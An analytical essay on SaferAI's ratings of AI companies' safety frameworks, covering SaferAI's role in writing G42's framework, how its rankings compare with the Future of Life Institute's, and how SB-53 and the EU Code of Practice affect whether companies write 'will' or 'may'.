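SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, then ranked it third out of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one on the list of rated companies and one on the sentence reporting the leading scores. Each footnote is the same single sentence, which states that SaferAI "contributed to the process" of writing the framework. The footnotes leave out which parts SaferAI worked on, whether G42 paid for the help, and whether anyone who helped also scored the framework.

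Raters might be generous to a framework their colleagues worked on. Even if the raters were fair, G42 could have an advantage because its advisers knew SaferAI's criteria. A framework written with their help might include the committees and audits raters look for, described in the terms they use, and score higher than the framework of an equally careful company that had never spoken to SaferAI.

G42's marks are consistent with some of this. It gets 90% for its risk committee, external audits, security targets and information sharing, but 7% for setting a risk tolerance and 0% for board oversight. Advisers trying to maximise the score would be unlikely to have left out the last two, though they may have recommended things that G42 refused.

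The conflict of interest affects G42's place much more than the wider findings. Without G42, the peer ceiling would fall by only about one and a half points, and most of that drop would come from the score for a management risk committee, where no other company exceeds 25%. SaferAI could address the conflict by having an outsider score G42 and printing the disclosure beside the company's score in the table.

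### Why other ratings put Google DeepMind above Meta

SaferAI ranks Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both put Google DeepMind well ahead.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, March 2026 | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, overall | C (2.08) | D (1.10) |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, safety frameworks only | C+ | D+ |
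| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, safety frameworks only | C | C− |

Stelling and colleagues put the difference down to scope, because the other two ratings also count safety research and model cards.

This explains much, but not all, of the difference. When the Future of Life Institute graded only the companies' frameworks in December 2025, its reviewers still put Google DeepMind a full grade ahead, about the same as the overall gap. They used SaferAI's categories, so they reached different judgments on nearly the same scope.

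By July 2026 the gap on frameworks had narrowed to a third of a grade. The reviewers praised Meta for strong threat modelling, as SaferAI's raters had, but found its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They credited Google DeepMind for matching its security to RAND's levels but criticised it for having no audit and no clear decision-maker. SaferAI noted most of the same points. Which company ranks higher depends on how much weight Meta's threat scenarios get relative to Google DeepMind's security levels. SaferAI's fixed weights put the two companies only one point apart, so its ranking doesn't really contradict the institute's.

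### How the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's work

The institute's July 2025 score sheets included percentage scores calculated with SaferAI's weights. For the July 2026 index, the institute again took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers did all the grading. Frameworks are one of six domains, and the overall grade is the average of all six.

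The seven reviewers are researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each grades the domains closest to their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages the results. On frameworks, the reviewers gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

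That order matches SaferAI's except for Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute's grades are the closest thing to a second opinion on SaferAI's scores, but they aren't fully independent. If SaferAI's evidence missed a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily miss it too. The reviewers also graded newer versions of some frameworks. SaferAI publishes a reason for every mark, while the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so companies have less to dispute in the institute's grades.

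According to the index, SaferAI updated its own analysis in July 2026, four months after the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the March scores may no longer be its latest.

### What companies have said in reply

Google DeepMind correctly objected that the July 2025 ratings left out some of its safety work. But the company could address this by committing in its framework to continue that work. If it chooses not to, outsiders have some evidence of how firmly it intends to continue.

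Mistral AI, which SaferAI no longer rates, objected to a different assessment, the Future of Life Institute's index. After coming last in July 2026, the company told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral AI releases open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted the company many times but received no response to its survey.

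The same objection would be partly valid against SaferAI's criteria. A company that gives away a model's weights has no reason to protect them from theft afterwards, and it cannot monitor how people use the copies they download. The targets and measures for security and misuse together count for about 12 of SaferAI's 100 points. These criteria would still partly apply to an open developer, since it can keep a model secure until it decides that release is safe.

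The other criteria apply at least as well to open models. A developer of open models still has to decide which risks to look for, how much risk to accept and who approves a release. It arguably needs to make these decisions more carefully than developers of closed models do, because it cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Two purposes for a framework

What a low score means depends on the purpose of the company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes. A company can use its framework to develop its own risk management, recording its current approach and revising it as it learns, or to let regulators, investors and the public hold it to account.

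Suppose a company writes that it "may pause development where appropriate". This is reasonable as a working note, because the company may not yet know which test results should make it stop. But it is nearly useless for holding the company to account, because the company complies with its framework whether or not it pauses.

SaferAI designed its rating for accountability, so a commitment that says a company "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". A company that wanted only to learn could fairly complain that the raters penalised it for admitting uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to experimentation than to accountability, and leave readers to decide which purpose matters.

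That conclusion seems a little generous to the companies. Learning is a good excuse for a vague threshold, but not for the omissions SaferAI found. A company using its framework to learn would presumably look for risks it hadn't thought of, and every company scores 10% or less on that. It would also monitor released models for new dangers and use what it found to update its risk models, but nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on each. And it would record its reasons for changing its commitments, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified the weaker commitments in their 2025 revisions.

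### What the law adds

California and the European Union both use companies' frameworks to hold them accountable. California's SB-53 requires a company to follow its own framework, including what it says about models the company uses internally, and carries fines of up to $1 million. The EU's Code of Practice sets criteria for what the framework must contain.

Under SB-53, much of what a company can be fined for depends on what the company itself has written. The law therefore gives some force to a precise promise, such as Naver's to test its models every three months, if it applies to the company that made the promise. It adds little force to a promise to act "as appropriate". Because of this difference, a company's lawyers may advise it to replace "will" with "may" throughout.

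Firm language scores higher in SaferAI's rating, which gives companies a reason to use it even though they could be penalized for breaking their own safety policies. It isn't obvious which pressure is stronger, but a few points in the rating probably matter less, since most customers have never heard of it. A $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on its models, but a finding that it broke its own policy could damage its reputation and help people who sue it.

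The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. This is what we would expect if the threat of fines led companies to describe their risk management more fully but make fewer commitments. But competition explains the changes to the pause promises at least as well, since some of the companies made them conditional on what their rivals do.

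xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in August 2025, while SB-53 was before the California legislature. Google DeepMind made a similar change in September, shortly after the legislature had passed the bill. The timing fits the liability explanation too, but nobody has shown that the bill influenced either company's wording.

A company can also put its legal duties and its ambitions in separate documents. Anthropic, for example, has published a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents could keep the one regulators rely on short and cautious, and put its bolder promises in the other. Whether a regulator could enforce those promises would depend on which document counts as the framework.

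Rules about what a framework must include, like those in the EU's Code, partly solve this problem. If a regulator requires every framework to contain measurable thresholds, a company can't escape liability by leaving them out. SaferAI's criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but Stelling and colleagues have not matched the two item by item, so a score of 34% or 8% doesn't show whether a company complies with the Code.
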